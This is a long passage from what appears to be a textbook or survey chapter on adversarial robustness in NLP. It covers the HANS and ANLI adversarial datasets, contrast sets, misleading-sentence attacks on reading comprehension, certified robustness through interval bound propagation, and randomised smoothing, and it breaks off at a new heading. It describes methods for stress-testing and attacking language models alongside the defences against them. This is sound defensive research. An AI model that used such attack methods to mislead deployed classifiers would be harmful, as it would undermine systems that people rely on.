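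"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested BERT and three other models trained on MultiNLI: DA, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads the words in sequence; and SPINN, which combines them according to a parse tree. Every model scored at least 93% on examples where a heuristic gives the right answer. The table shows their accuracy on examples where the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

| Model | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
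|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT's overall accuracy on HANS is about 55%, which is close to chance, but separating the items by correct label shows that it predicted entailment almost every time. Its few correct answers on non-entailed pairs came from particular constructions. It was right on 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but on none where the second sentence only swapped the subject and object.

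Online workers averaged 76% on HANS, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded everyone who failed simple control questions, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so the difficulty of the examples alone can't explain the models' lopsided errors. The training data seems to be the main cause, since adding HANS-like pairs to it removed most of the errors in every network except DA.

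### One hundred copies of BERT

A single trained model can give a misleading impression of its design. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI. On the HANS items where relying on lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, they scored between 5% and 55%. On the items that swap subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, so chance determines which one a training run reaches.

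Suppose a researcher trains one copy of each of two model designs, and the copies score 10% and 50% on these items. Two copies of the same design could differ by that much, so the result would not be evidence that one design handles word order better. The researcher would need to train each design many times and compare the ranges of scores. Choosing the copy with the best MultiNLI score would not help much, because those scores barely differ between copies.

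In the original HANS study, the five-point gap between SPINN and BERT on constituent items is too small to rank the two designs, and BERT's complete failure on swapped subjects and objects could partly be due to chance. BERT's poor score on subsequence items is more reliable, because the 100 copies were reasonably consistent outside the lexical overlap items.

### Small edits that change the answer

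HANS uses artificial sentences, which leaves open whether models also fail on text closer to their training data. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) tested this in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*. They took premises from SNLI's training set and replaced one word or short phrase in each to make a hypothesis. For example, a man holding a saxophone becomes a man holding an electric guitar, which is a contradiction under SNLI's rule that both sentences describe the same event. Every replacement word also occurs in SNLI's training data, so no model could fail merely because a word was new. Three workers checked each pair.

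ESIM's accuracy fell from 87.9% on SNLI to 65.6% on the new pairs, and DA's fell from 84.7% to 51.9%. The new pairs are easier for people, whose estimated accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI. KIM, a version of ESIM that also uses word relations from WordNet, scored 83.5% on the new pairs, which suggests that the other models mainly lacked information about how the words are related.

ESIM made more errors on words and word pairs that were rare in its training data. It scored 96.1% on colours, which are common in SNLI, and 3.3% on planets, which are rare. It was right 40.2% of the time when no contradiction in the training data had the original word in its premise and the replacement in its hypothesis, and 91.4% of the time when five to nine did. The model had evidently learned that particular pairs of words conflict, but not a general rule that covers new pairs.

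The total scores can mislead because 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions. A program that always answered contradiction would get 87%, more than any model in the study. ESIM's 99.7% on synonyms is also less impressive than it looks, since a program that assumed entailment whenever the sentences shared most of their words would do as well. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and recommend using the set only alongside SNLI's ordinary test set.

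Contrast sets apply the idea of small edits to many tasks. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to edit existing test items slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. For example, the statement that school uniforms emphasise social divisions counts against the claim that pupils should wear uniforms, but in favour of the claim that schools should ban them. Formally, a contrast set for an item $x$ is a sample from

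$$\{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \epsilon\},$$

where $y'$ is the right answer for the edited item $x'$ and $d$ measures how different the two items are. In practice, the experts judged closeness themselves. Because the right answer changes, these edits test for overstability.

Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. They built contrast sets for ten datasets, but not for SNLI or MultiNLI. Three of the ten show the range, with scores given as accuracy for film reviews and BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and as F1 for DROP (questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage).

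| Dataset | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

Consistency is bound to be lower than accuracy because a single error makes the whole set count as a failure. In the film review data, where each set pairs an original with one edited version, the model failed on about 6% of originals and 16% of edited reviews, and it got at least one review wrong in 22% of pairs. It therefore rarely failed on both reviews in a pair, so when it failed, it usually gave both the same label. People's scores barely changed, from 94.3% on the originals to 93.9% on the edited reviews.

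Like an unsuccessful attack, a high score on a contrast set does not guarantee that a model is robust, because the experts who wrote the set included only a few of the possible edits.

### Adversarial NLI: writing against a model

Gardner and colleagues deliberately kept models out of the writing process. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, did the opposite and asked online workers to write hypotheses that a particular model would get wrong. Their dataset, ANLI, comes from three rounds of the same cycle:

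1. **Write.** A worker sees a short passage and a target label, and writes a hypothesis to fit the label.
2. **Predict.** The model labels the pair, and the worker sees the probabilities. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If it is wrong, the worker explains why the model might have failed.
3. **Verify.** Two other people label each pair that misled the model. If they disagree, a third decides.
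4. **Retrain.** Confirmed errors supply the development and test sets. Other confirmed errors go into the training set, together with the pairs that the model labelled correctly. The researchers train a stronger model on all the data so far, and it becomes the adversary for the next round.

One passage in the third round describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The model labeled this hypothesis neutral, but the passage entails it.

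| Round | Model to mislead | Source of passages | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa, several copies | Wikipedia | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, several copies | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 17.5% | 8.6% |

RoBERTa is similar to BERT but was pretrained more thoroughly. The average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 in the first round to 6.4 in the others, so the models became harder to mislead. The last two columns show that the checks confirmed only about half of the apparent errors in rounds 2 and 3, which is why verification matters.

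Nie and colleagues then trained several models on SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset converted to NLI. The last row is for a RoBERTa model trained and tested on the hypotheses alone.

| Model | MultiNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 89.6% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 91.0% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
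| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 60.2% | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

In rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI, RoBERTa scored less than three points higher when it saw the premise than when it saw only the hypothesis. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard the items are. But the hypothesis-only model also beat the 33% expected from guessing, so ANLI has artifacts of its own, evidently from the writing habits of people trying to mislead a model. These cues differ from those in SNLI and MultiNLI, because a hypothesis-only model trained on just those two datasets scored between 29% and 33% on ANLI.

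### Does ANLI measure only its adversaries' weaknesses?

Gardner and colleagues wrote their test items without using a model, because items chosen to defeat one model may reflect that model's quirks rather than the task. The ANLI scores give this objection some support, since the choice of adversary affects how models rank. RoBERTa beats BERT by 5 points on MultiNLI and by 16 on round 1, where the workers were trying to mislead BERT. On rounds 2 and 3, where they were trying to mislead RoBERTa, its lead over BERT shrinks to less than one point, and XLNet overtakes RoBERTa.

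Nie and colleagues reply that in rounds 2 and 3 the workers faced a randomly chosen copy of RoBERTa on each turn, so they could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. RoBERTa models still scored only about 20%, well below chance, on the items written against them. However, the copies share a design and pretraining data, so random selection rules out quirks of one training run but not of RoBERTa in general. A better answer is that BERT, trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, scored 29% on both rounds, although nobody had written those items against it.

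ANLI is therefore good evidence that the models of 2019 shared weaknesses, but a poor way to rank models closely related to its adversaries. Nie and colleagues labelled 500 items per round by type of reasoning and found that 58% needed outside knowledge or additional facts. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) extended this kind of analysis to all three development sets.

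### Models from 2025 and 2026

Large language models do much better on these sets without task-specific training. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, gave each model eight solved examples in the prompt and tested it on up to 500 items from each set.

| Model | SNLI | HANS | ANLI 1 | ANLI 2 | ANLI 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 88% | 71% | 61% | 62% |
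| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 87% | 74% | 64% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 73% | 69% | 62% | 60% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 81% | 70% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 60% | 75% | 56% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-4o's scores on the three ANLI rounds rose to 77%, 68% and 68% when the solved examples included an argument for every possible label and the model had to write such arguments before choosing a label. The method lowered some models' scores, including Gemini 1.5 Pro's on SNLI, which fell from 90% to 83%.

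The top scores from November 2026 are higher. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) report averages over the three ANLI rounds of 77.9% for Grok 4.7, 75.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and 71.4% for GPT-4o, compared with 56.1% for a RoBERTa trained on ANLI. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning switched off, scored only 57.7%. Grok 4.7 was the only model that reasoned before answering and the only one that did better on ANLI than on MultiNLI, though on just 400 items per task.

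Higher scores could come from better reading, from shortcuts, or from having seen the published items in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to separate these explanations by deleting every noun. "The pets are sitting on a couch" becomes "The are sitting on a", which leaves a person little to work with. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{altered}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c},$$

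where $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance. For example, a model that drops from 90% to 60% on a three-label task has an $R$ of 47. On MultiNLI, the models that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% of their advantage without nouns. On ANLI they kept only 14% to 29%. Grok 4.7 again differed, keeping 43% and 38%.

The evidence suggests that memorising MultiNLI doesn't explain this contrast. For the open models, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared items whose premises occur in a public pretraining corpus with items whose premises don't. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. The corpus contained the premises of 72% of ANLI round 1 items, since those premises come from Wikipedia, but only 1% to 4% of long hypotheses in ANLI or MultiNLI. This check finds only word-for-word copies, and only the companies that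 own closed models can run it on those models' training data. It also didn't cover HANS, whose few templates would be easy to learn from examples.

Newly written items are a better control for memorisation. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two language models, separate from the eight they tested, write hypotheses either in MultiNLI's style or without its best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). The order reversed when only nouns and verbs were kept, a change that removed cue words such as "no" and "never". No model could have memorised these items, so the models must be able to use the cues.

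A person who had to guess from a sentence without nouns might also rely on a word like "never", so these results don't show that the models need the cues when the text is complete. On complete items without cues, the eight models scored between 93% and 98%. These items are easier than most because the researchers kept only those where the volunteers agreed with the intended label, but the scores are still hard to explain by the old shortcuts.

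### When people disagree about the label

Some of the remaining errors may be due to wrong labels. Glockner and colleagues put human agreement with SNLI's labels at about 88%, below GPT-4o's 91%. On MultiNLI, all 100 copies of BERT disagreed with the labels on the same 526 of 9,815 items, and some of those labels are doubtful. For example, one premise gives the share of a company's hospital beds that are empty, and the hypothesis attributes the same figure to a report. The official label is entailment, although the premise mentions no report.

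Writing items against a model can make this worse, because a worker who is looking for model errors will also find pairs where the model's answer is a reasonable alternative reading. Verification removes many of these, but not all. If 60% of people would accept the worker's label, two verifiers would both accept it 36% of the time, and they would disagree and a third would accept it another 29% of the time, so the pair would enter the test set about 65% of the time. Of the ANLI items that Nie and colleagues analysed, an expert judged 3% to 4% to be ambiguous or debatable. Honda and Oka describe a case where GPT-4o inferred that a film was not in English because it had won the Academy Award for Best Foreign Language Film. They found the reasoning sensible, but it contradicted the official label.

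One remedy is to collect many more labels for each pair. ChaosNLI has 100 for each of its items, which include pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses it to test seven open reasoning models. If 55 people choose entailment and 45 choose neutral, ordinary accuracy counts "neutral" as wrong. Comparing the model's probabilities with the human distribution gives credit to a model whose probabilities are similarly divided.

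## Training against altered inputs and proving limits on error

Retraining a model on examples like those it fails is both a defence and a way to investigate why it fails. The new examples should fix the problem if the original training data lacked them, but they won't help if the network can't represent the distinction that the test requires. A higher score after retraining is still hard to interpret, because the model may have learned the skill or only learned to recognise the test.

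### Retraining on misleading sentences

Jia and Liang generated a misleading sentence for every SQuAD training question, leaving out the workers' corrections because of their cost. They trained BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered passages together, and trained a second copy on the originals alone as a control. They also wrote a variant of the test, ADDSENTMOD. It puts the sentence at the start of the passage and uses different fake answers, so that a question about a person gets "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The F1 scores were:

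| Test | Ordinary training | With ADDSENT sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| ADDSENT | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| ADDSENTMOD | 34.3 | 39.2 |

BiDAF seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a short list of fake answers. If it had learned to check names and dates against the question, it would have handled both versions.

ADDSENTMOD changes both the position of the added sentence and the fake answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang and Bansal, 2018) separated these changes, using a stronger version of BiDAF. After training on ADDSENT sentences, the model scored 79.6 on ADDSENT. Moving the added sentence to the front lowered the score to 52.0, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it to 46.9, so position accounts for most of the loss. A model trained with the sentence always in front scored 79.8 when the sentence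 came first and 60.2 when it came last.

Wang and Bansal then removed both cues from the training data. They put each sentence at a random position and drew its fake answer from all the SQuAD answers of the right type. The resulting model scored between 76.0 and 77.5 on all four versions of the test, and its score on ordinary questions fell only from 84.7 to 83.5. Much of BiDAF's original weakness therefore came from its training data. But the misleading sentences in all four versions are altered questions rewritten as statements, so these scores don't measure how the model would handle other kinds of misleading text.

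Wang and Bansal also gave the model information it lacked about words. They marked each word in the question or passage that had a synonym or antonym in the other, according to WordNet. With ordinary training, the marks raised the ADDSENT score only from 42.5 to 44.6. With the varied misleading sentences in the training data, they raised it from 77.0 to 78.9 and recovered most of the loss on ordinary questions. Ordinary SQuAD passages probably contain too few misleading sentences for a model to learn how to use the marks.

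### Withholding some kinds of sentence

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, but DA still scored only 26% on pairs where the lexical overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer. DA's architecture ignores word order, so no amount of training data can teach it the difference between "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

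BERT could have reached 100% by memorising the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues retrained each model five times, leaving out six of the 30 sentence types each time, and tested it on the missing types. Some of BERT's results, in per cent, were:

| Withheld type | Correct label | MultiNLI only | With the other HANS types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Non-entailment | 0 | 100 |
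| "Probably the artists saw the authors" → "The artists saw the authors" | Non-entailment | 8 | 84 |
| "Because the banker ran, ..." → "The banker ran" | Entailment | 100 | 3 |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" → "The tourists supported the authors" | Entailment | 100 | 0 |

All four models scored zero on the passive sentence in the last row. With these pairs withheld, every passive premise among the added pairs was labeled non-entailment, and BERT appears to have learned that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis.

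The average over all the withheld types is a fairer measure than the best and worst rows. BERT's overall accuracy on types missing from the training data rose only from 55% to 64%. It rose from 12% to 56% on the 15 non-entailed types but fell from 98% to 73% on the 15 entailed ones. Much of the improvement on non-entailed pairs came from BERT answering "non-entailment" more often on both kinds of pair. Individual rows may also depend on chance, as the HANS scores of the 100 copies of BERT did.

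Some of what BERT learned from the HANS-like pairs carried over to other data. McCoy and colleagues tested it on an outside set of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog, whose vocabulary differs from that of HANS. Training on the HANS-like pairs raised accuracy on short non-entailed comparisons from 28% to 73%, and on long ones from 26% to 33%. Accuracy on the entailed comparisons stayed at 100%, so a general shift towards non-entailment can't explain this gain.

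### A skill or a defence against one test

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) turned this kind of retraining into a general method for diagnosing why a model fails a difficult test. They train the model further on a few examples from the difficult test, then measure its scores on both that test and the ordinary one. If the difficult score recovers and the ordinary score doesn't fall, they conclude that the original training data lacked variety. If neither score changes, they suspect a weakness in the model itself. A drop in the ordinary score suggests that the two datasets conflict, perhaps because each has its own artifacts.

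"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" further trained models on small numbers of examples from the "stress tests" that Aakanksha Naik and colleagues had made from MultiNLI. One test adds "and true is true" to each hypothesis, which lowers a model's accuracy, but training on 100 examples was enough for ESIM to recover more than 90% of the lost accuracy. Training on misspelled words helped very little, even for a version of ESIM that reads characters. On a test of numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed ESIM's entire accuracy gap but substantially lowered its score on MultiNLI.

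ESIM probably did not learn arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules solve more than 80% of the numerical test. For instance, 35% of the test's hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral.

A model can learn to ignore one fixed phrase, just as BiDAF learned to ignore the last sentence, so the quick recovery on "and true is true" shows only that the weakness is easy to fix for that phrase. To find out whether the fix works on other irrelevant phrases, researchers have to change the details that shouldn't matter, withhold whole types of example from training, and include similar-looking items with the opposite label.

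The best evidence that a model has learned a skill is improvement on a test that its training didn't imitate. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) trained RoBERTa on SQuAD while shifting its word vectors in directions chosen to cause errors, without adding any sentences. This raised F1 by about 5 points on ADDSENT and ADDONESENT, and a refined version added another point. The gain is far smaller than BiDAF's 36 points, but it can't come from the model recognising where ADDSENT puts its sentences or which fake answers it uses.

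Such transfer can also fail completely. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) fine-tuned the model Laya on 2,818 ordinary rows and 761 extra rows containing one or more families of attack. The control used 761 repeated ordinary rows instead, so any difference must come from the attacks, not the amount of training. Training on any single family changed the success rate of a withheld family, which attacks descriptions, by at most 0.6 percentage points.

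### Bounding every replacement at once

However varied the training, a test covers only the alterations that someone has tried. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, instead proved that certain models give the right label for every alteration in a stated set. For each word $x_i$ of a text $x$, let $S(x, i)$ be the allowed replacements, including $x_i$ itself. The set of allowed texts is

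$$B(x) = \{\tilde{x} : \tilde{x}_i \in S(x, i) \text{ for every } i\}.$$

Each word could be replaced with up to eight nearby words from a table of counter-fitted word vectors, excluding replacements that made the text much less probable under a language model. The median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ allowed versions, too many to check one by one.

Interval bound propagation calculates with ranges instead of single values. For each coordinate of a word's vector, the program finds the lowest value $l$ and the highest value $u$ among the allowed words. These ranges form a box that contains the vectors of all the allowed words. The program then works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output.

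A linear layer computes $z = Wx + b$. Let $m = (l + u)/2$ be the centre of the input box and $r = (u - l)/2$ its radius, so that every allowed input is $m + d$ with $|d_j| \le r_j$. Output $k$ is then

$$z_k = \sum_j W_{kj} m_j + b_k + \sum_j W_{kj} d_j.$$

The last sum is largest when $d_j = r_j$ for every positive weight and $d_j = -r_j$ for every negative one, which makes it $\sum_j |W_{kj}| r_j$. Reversing all the signs gives the smallest value. The outputs therefore lie in a box with

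$$\text{centre } Wm + b \quad \text{and} \quad \text{radius } |W| r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute value of each weight.

Many networks follow a linear layer with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because a ReLU's output never decreases as its input rises, it maps the range $[l, u]$ to $[\max(0, l), \max(0, u)]$. Jia and colleagues derived similar rules for softmax and multiplication, which extended the method to LSTMs and attention.

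### A worked example with eight texts

Suppose a tiny classifier reads three-word reviews and represents each word with a single number. A positive final score means a positive review. Each word has two options:

| Position | Options | Centre | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | truly (1.0), really (0.6) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | great (2.0), good (1.2) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | film (0.2), movie (−0.2) | 0 | 0.2 |

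The network computes two intermediate values and a score:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 + 0.6), \quad s = h_1 - h_2 - 0.5.$$

1. Before the ReLU, $h_1$ has centre $0.8 + 1.6 - 0 = 2.4$ and radius $0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8$. Its range is $[1.6, 3.2]$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged.
2. Before the ReLU, $h_2$ has centre $0.8 - 1.6 + 0 + 0.6 = -0.2$ and the same radius, so its range is $[-1.0, 0.6]$. The ReLU turns this into $[0, 0.6]$, with centre 0.3 and radius 0.3.
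3. The score has centre $2.4 - 0.3 - 0.5 = 1.6$ and radius $0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1$, which gives the range $[0.5, 2.7]$.

The whole range is above zero, so one calculation proves that all eight texts, from "truly great film" to "really good movie", get a positive label.

The bound is also looser than it needs to be. Running the eight texts separately gives scores between 0.9 and 2.7. A score of 0.5 would require $h_1$ to take its lowest value, which requires "really", and $h_2$ to take its highest, which requires "truly". The calculation treats the two ranges as independent, although both depend on the same word. If the network subtracted 1.2 instead of 0.5, the lower bound would be −0.2 and the proof would fail, even though all eight texts would still score at least 0.2, so a failed proof doesn't show that a harmful replacement exists.

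Jia and colleagues therefore trained their models to have tight bounds. They minimized a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst-case loss, and gradually expanded the boxes to full size during training. The model also learns to transform the word vectors so that a box fits each set of replacements closely. Without this transformation, they could prove the model's classifications correct for at most 52.2% of IMDB development reviews.

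### What the proof covers

Jia and colleagues compared this training with data augmentation, which adds four randomly altered copies of each training text. They measured accuracy under a genetic attack and certified accuracy, the share of items for which the model's prediction is proved correct for every allowed version of the text. The results below are percentages for a convolutional network on IMDB and a network that sums word vectors on SNLI.

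| Training | IMDB, attacked | IMDB, certified | SNLI, attacked | SNLI, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9 | 0.1 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| Augmentation | 35.2 | 0.3 | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| Certified | 75.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

True worst-case accuracy lies between the accuracy under attack and the certified lower bound, because the attack may miss a harmful text and the bound may be loose. With certified training on IMDB, the two figures differ by less than one point. On SNLI, augmentation does almost as well as certified training under attack, probably because short hypotheses have far fewer altered versions, but its two figures differ by about 60 points. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

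The guarantee covers only the words in $S(x, i)$. It doesn't cover misspellings, paraphrases, added or deleted words, or synonyms found only in a different thesaurus. On SNLI, it also doesn't cover changes to the premise. Recent work such as *S-GBT* (2026) still defines its guarantee over a fixed set of nearby words.

The set may also include words it should leave out. Chiang and Lee found that counter-fitted tables contain very few synonyms that fit the context, so some of the allowed texts probably deserve a different label. A proof that the model never changes its answer then guarantees overstability on those texts. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in one group that contained both "excellent" and "terrible". They avoided this drift in meaning by allowing only one step from the original word.

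Certified training also has to protect against points in the box that don't correspond to any word. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) used a smaller region, the convex hull, which contains only weighted averages of the allowed words' vectors. The method uses a gradient search to look for the point in this region with the highest loss, then trains the model on it. An LSTM trained this way scored 79.0% on IMDB under the genetic attack, compared with 64.7% for the LSTM that Jia and colleagues trained and 75.0% for their best model. The method doesn't prove a limit on error, because the search can miss the worst point.

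### The 2021 comparison of defences

Dong and colleagues' method is a form of adversarial training, in which the program looks for a harmful change at each step and trains the model to withstand it. Most versions don't use a list of synonyms. They add a small shift $\delta$ to the text's word vectors $X$ and solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X + \delta), y\big) \right],$$

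where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the shift.

Randomised smoothing instead classifies many random copies of a text and combines the answers. SAFER makes the copies by swapping in synonyms, and RanMASK by hiding words. Hiding words limits how many copies an attacker can affect. Suppose each copy hides each word with probability 0.9, and the attacker changes three words. At least one changed word is visible in $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%, of copies. Even if all of those copies switched to the wrong label, a label that had won more than about 77% of copies of the original text would keep its majority. The method estimates these shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

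Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared eleven defences for BERT under the same attacks. They limited how many words an attack could change and how many queries it could make, and did not let the defenders see the attack's synonyms. The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by accuracy under TextFooler, in per cent.

| Defence | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
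| None | 94.5 / 19.1 | 92.1 / 10.3 |
| Augmentation with attacked texts | 94.4 / 38.6 | 91.9 / 19.0 |
| FreeLB (adversarial training) | 94.7 / 31.6 | 93.0 / 29.4 |
| FreeLB++ (larger shifts) | 95.1 / 51.5 | 93.2 / 45.3 |
| SAFER (smoothing) | 94.3 / 31.8 | 91.5 / 39.5 |
| RanMASK (smoothing) | 91.7 / 37.9 | 92.3 / 22.0 |

FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' own variant, removes the limit on the shift and takes more steps to find a harmful one. It had the best results here, but RanMASK did better on AG News against BERT-Attack, by 49.5% to 41.8%. Even FreeLB++ lost more than 40 points under TextFooler.

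The benchmark also revealed two ways of overstating a defence's robustness. One is to give the defender the attacker's synonyms, which raised SAFER's accuracy on AG News from 31.8% to 46.6%. The other is to combine the copies' answers by vote. Li and colleagues averaged the scores, but when they switched to voting, SAFER's accuracy under attack rose to 78.6%. Nearly all the copies of a text tend to vote the same way, so a single replacement rarely changes the count, and TextFooler can't use the count to identify which replacements are helping. The increase therefore reflects the attack's weakness more than the model's robustness.

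Input cleaning, which Li and colleagues did not test, tries to remove harmful edits before classification. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) does this by reconstructing the text several times, and reports good protection for small fine-tuned models without information about which words the attacker may use. *MaskPure* (2024) combines random cleaning with a guarantee for up to $d$ changed tokens, which makes it similar to randomised smoothing. Cleaning may also replace an odd but correct word and so remove the evidence for the right label.

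### Larger models and harmless changes

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) fine-tuned classifiers of different sizes and attacked them with a gradient search. Larger models were not reliably more robust, and on one task size made no difference. But they learned more from each example in adversarial training. The attacks' success rate rose smoothly with the computing power used to run them.

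Smoothing transfers easily to large models because it doesn't depend on their design, but it requires running the model many times for each answer. *CluCERT* (2025) aims to reduce this computation. It also criticises an earlier method for having a language model rewrite the altered copies of the input, because nobody can verify that the rewrites fit the context.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen-3-8B on classification tasks with prompts that were changed at random rather than by an attacker. The changes altered the prompt's layout or added typing errors, markup or invisible characters. They kept only tasks where the changes lowered accuracy by more than 1%, so the average drop in accuracy is larger than it would be on a random selection of tasks.

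Zhou and colleagues found that harmless changes to a prompt often push a model's scores in a consistent direction. For example, if layout changes lower the score for "yes" by an average of 0.8, adding 0.8 back would correct many of the errors. They used linear regression to predict this shift for each input, then subtracted it. This requires pairs of clean and altered prompts but no correct answers. The table shows average changes in per cent. The first and last columns are relative to the model's original accuracy on clean prompts.

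| Change and model | Accuracy lost | Share of loss recovered | Effect on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, Llama | 26.2 | 20.1 | −4.9 |
| Layout, Olmo | 16.7 | 67.8 | −3.7 |
| Layout, Qwen | 17.9 | 93.4 | −2.9 |
| Text, Llama | 21.3 | 66.4 | −16.4 |
| Text, Olmo | 26.9 | 51.1 | −12.8 |
| Text, Qwen | 2.8 | 55.2 | −1.1 |

The share of the lost score that corrections recovered varied greatly between tasks, especially for Llama with layout changes (standard deviation 96.6 points). On GSM8K, text changes lowered Qwen's score by 34.3 points. A correction at layer 8 recovered 69% of that loss, but one at layer 32 made the score worse.

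Zhou and colleagues also computed certificates that a model will answer at least 90% of an item's random variants correctly. For variants with layout changes, the correction raised the share of certified items from 9.4% to 55.7% for Qwen and from 7.9% to 17.4% for Llama. These certificates are much weaker than those from interval bound propagation, because they allow errors on up to 10% of the variants and an attacker could look for those.

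### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The IMDB model reached only 86% on its own training data, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. Having to keep the same label across a whole box seems to prevent the model from using some distinctions that matter in ordinary reviews.

Other defences reduce accuracy on the original data less, and the size of the drop depends on how researchers mix the training data. Liu and colleagues lowered BiDAF's ordinary SQuAD score by 7% when they continued its training on ADDONESENT items alone, while Jia and Liang's mixture of original and altered passages lowered it by less than one point. Training with the HANS-like pairs slightly raised BERT's MultiNLI accuracy but lowered DA's from 72.4% to 66.0%. DA doesn't represent the word order that separates the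 new pairs from the old ones, so fitting the new labels makes it misclassify some MultiNLI examples it previously got right.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often altered inputs arrive. If a defence gains $g$ points on altered inputs and loses $c$ points on ordinary ones, it raises average accuracy when the share of altered inputs is above

$$\frac{c}{c + g}.$$

For certified training on IMDB, $c$ is 8 and $g$ is about 67, so the defence gives a net benefit if more than 11% of reviews contain the most harmful replacements an attacker can find. Multiplying the averages from Zhou and colleagues gives a rough estimate of when their correction does the same. For Qwen, more than about 15% of prompts must have an unfamiliar layout, while for Llama, more than half of prompts must contain text changes. Adding a penalty to the regression can reduce the loss on clean prompts, and on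 one task some settings removed the loss entirely.

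## Small input changes that make generators produce nonsense

A program can easily check whether a classifier's label or an extracted answer is correct. Free text is harder to check, because a generator's changed output after an input edit may just be another correct wording. Most of the early experiments therefore used machine translation, where the source sentence limits which outputs are correct.

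### When a changed output is an error

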